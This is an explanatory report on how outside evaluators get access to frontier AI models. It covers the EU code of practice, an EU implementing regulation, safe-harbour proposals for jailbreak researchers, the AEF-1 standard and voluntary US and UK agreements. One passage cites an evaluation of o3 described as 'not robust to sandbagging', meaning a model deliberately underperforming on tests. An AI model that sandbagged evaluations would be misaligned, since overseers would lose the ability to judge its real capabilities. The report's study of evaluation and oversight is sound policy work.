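*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes today's evaluators as dependent on "company goodwill". It notes that a few specialised private organisations and government agencies do most of the evaluation work, mostly with the same access as the public. It argues that evaluators' access and finances should be secure whatever they find.

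The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to complement their own. This leaves each company to decide when an outside test is appropriate. Companies have good reasons to screen evaluators, as the theft of METR's key showed, but screening also lets them avoid the evaluators most likely to embarrass them.

The threat of losing access can influence a report even if nobody mentions it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears he will lose a job offer and his next invitation to test if his report is unflattering. This hypothetical doesn't show that any real evaluator has softened a finding. But METR and Redwood admitted that they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack partly with the aim of keeping developers willing to invite outsiders.

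Governments can also have trouble getting access. In 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers began, the European Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. At the time, AISI was the only government body that had been able to test Mythos directly.

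### Legal protection for testers

Researchers can also test a closed model through an ordinary customer account. But someone who looks for jailbreaks behaves much like someone who wants to misuse the model, and the company may suspend the account or threaten legal action.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for good-faith research, in which companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules and to protect them from losing their accounts. The second promise matters because researchers without accounts cannot continue their work, even if no court would rule against them. Longpre's group suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that companies alone would not decide who is acting in good faith.

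In a second proposal, in 2025, Longpre and colleagues called for standard reports of flaws that researchers find, company programmes to receive them, and a way to pass a report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. Software companies already have similar systems. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports broad support for both legal and technical protections among speakers at an October 2024 workshop, where staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft gave presentations.

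A safe harbour would protect people testing the public product but would not give them access to an unreleased model or a helpful-only version, so it would help most with finding weaknesses in safeguards after release. For embedded work, GovAI recommends writing legal protection into the contract and settling access rights before the review begins, so that a developer can't restrict access when a finding is awkward.

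### Research programmes and outside selection

Some companies offer researchers free or subsidised use of their services. Adan and colleagues mention Anthropic's API credits for safety research, and academic programmes from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure that are available in Africa. They say such credits give evaluators only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. They say evaluators fully control charitable grants for the period of the funding. A grant could pay for API use, but the developer could still close the account.

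Researchers may take part in a test without having access to the model. In a 2025 exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

Another approach is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes trusted institutions modelled on TÜV, the German bodies that inspect cars and machinery. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a public letter from September 2026, would instead leave the choice to companies but have each of them embed several organisations. No evaluator could be owned by an AI company, have other significant business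 with one, or accept payment that depended on its findings.

When several evaluators test a model, one who favors the company is less likely to determine the overall conclusion, especially if they publish their disagreements. Using several would not help much if the company chose them all because they favor it.

An outsider choosing evaluators would need to know who is qualified. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the EU's AI Office asks who could grade embedded evaluators and suggests a regulator as one possibility. It plans to discuss this at a workshop in January 2027.

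### The rules compared

The main rules and agreements differ in the access they mention and in whether anyone has to comply.

| Rule or agreement | Access it mentions | Does it bind? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Internal values and versions with the fewest safeguards; after release, access by API, on site or by download | Companies choose whether to sign | Published July 2025 |
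| EU Regulation 2026/1755 | API, internal access, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Yes, when the Commission demands access | In force since 10 August 2026 |
| AEF-1 standard | Open-ended queries at least, ideally internal values | No | Version 1, updated 4 December 2025 |
| US institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Major new models, before and after release | Companies joined voluntarily | August 2024 |
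| UK institute's arrangements | Agreed with each company | Companies take part voluntarily | First assessments in 2023 |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| California's frontier AI transparency law | None, but developers must report on outside evaluators' involvement | Yes, for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### The EU code before release

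The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice offers one way to meet them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by July 2026. X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

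The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model for serious risks before its release. The evaluators should get "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information, such as the system prompt and past test results, and enough computing power and engineering support.

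The words "as appropriate" give developers a lot of discretion. A signatory could argue that a particular test doesn't need gradients, which is why Charnock and colleagues could match the code to three different levels of access. Similarly, the code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests, so a ten-day test doesn't automatically violate it, though the developer would need a good reason why less time was enough.

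The code's list of the types of access for these tests does not mention a copy of the weights. Its security rules make an API the easier choice for an unreleased model. A signatory has to register every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and run background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read them. A developer could meet these conditions for a few evaluators, but each extra copy would add work.

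API access also creates a conflict between security and testing. The code recommends limiting the rate of a model's outputs to make its weights harder to steal, but also calls for developers to adapt rate limits during evaluations so that testers don't underestimate the model. A developer can meet both aims by raising the limit for the evaluator's account and monitoring that account more closely, as long as the developer doesn't store or analyse the test questions without permission.

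A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

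The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it gives developers some influence over whether they face an outside test. Evaluators must have suitable expertise and security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need. A small university group might fail on security alone. Regulators should therefore look at how a developer advertised the work and whom it turned away.

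### Free access after release

The code's provisions for released models would do more to widen API access. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and, where one exists, the helpful-only version. Signatories can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. The duty does not apply if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed.

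Developers still choose the evaluators, but they must publish their criteria for assessing applications, so a rejected applicant could check the decision against them. The code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate. A developer can also set stricter conditions for the helpful-only version than for the public version.

The code also contains a safe harbour, in which signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their tests or published findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, use their access for dangerous activities, misuse confidential user data or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the developer's public procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

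That procedure cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The limit can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A developer needs some time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but 30 business days is about six weeks, twice the time between Anthropic's releases of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so a finding could appear after the company has released a newer model.

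### Access that the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it can get access for its own evaluations. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

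The Commission can demand API access, source code, the weights or access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state as it runs, and ask for every level of access the developer's employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission needs a reason to demand the weights. It can set minimum speeds for the service and have the developer switch off logging that would record its tests.

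In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argued that access to weights and infrastructure was important because some risks cannot be found through an API alone. His example was METR's test of o3, which METR had called "not robust to sandbagging". But Uuk attributed this to METR's lack of access to the model's internal reasoning. A developer can provide that through an API, so the example supports better access more clearly than it supports sharing the weights.

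The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or from a standing list, or appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly. A developer can object to an expert but does not choose one. This is the clearest difference from the usual arrangement, in which the company being tested picks its evaluator.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These links do not automatically disqualify an expert. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

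Uuk did not want to copy that rule immediately, because few people are qualified to test frontier models and many of them work for the developers. He suggested allowing developers' recent employees to become evaluators until August 2028, then excluding anyone who had a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. He also wanted to ban evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after an evaluation. Unlike the draft, the final regulation requires experts to declare their interests, but its rules on experts do not include this ban.

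Nonprofits and universities cannot use these powers unless the Commission appoints them. The rules on access set no minimum length for a test and do not expressly mention a version of the model without safeguards, which Uuk had requested. The Commission could probably still ask for one, since its list of possible types of access is open-ended.

### AEF-1 and evaluators' own rules

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators. Its full title is "AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). According to the passage Charnock and colleagues quote from the standard, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

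According to Adan and colleagues, this means that evaluators can at least send open-ended queries and, ideally, see the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their results. An API test can meet this standard if the question can be answered without the model's internal values.

Bak-Coleman criticises the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar control by one. He also argues that it can't address the fear of losing future access. That problem is hard to fix through any standard for evaluators, because the developer controls access.

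SecureBio follows AEF-1 and adds other rules. It keeps some test questions private, and says developers have no authority to redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. The redaction rule is hard to reconcile with the first tier of Anthropic's embedded programme, in which SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A standard without legal force protects evaluators only to the extent that they can refuse contracts that conflict with it.

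### Voluntary agreements and American law

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not specify access to the models' weights or to the values they compute internally. The UK's AISI also relies on companies' consent because it has no regulation to enforce.

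Although access is voluntary, it has been extensive in some cases. Both institutes have received classifier scores, and AISI can test models with the cyber classifiers switched off. As government bodies, the institutes can also offer things private evaluators can't, such as expertise from national security agencies. However, a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law.

The White House accord is broader but less specific. NPR reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. The pledge does not specify whether the auditor or evaluator would query the model, examine its internals or only read documents, and it does not give any particular evaluator a right to access.

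California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to use outside evaluators or to give evaluators a minimum level of access. A developer could comply by publicly reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model.
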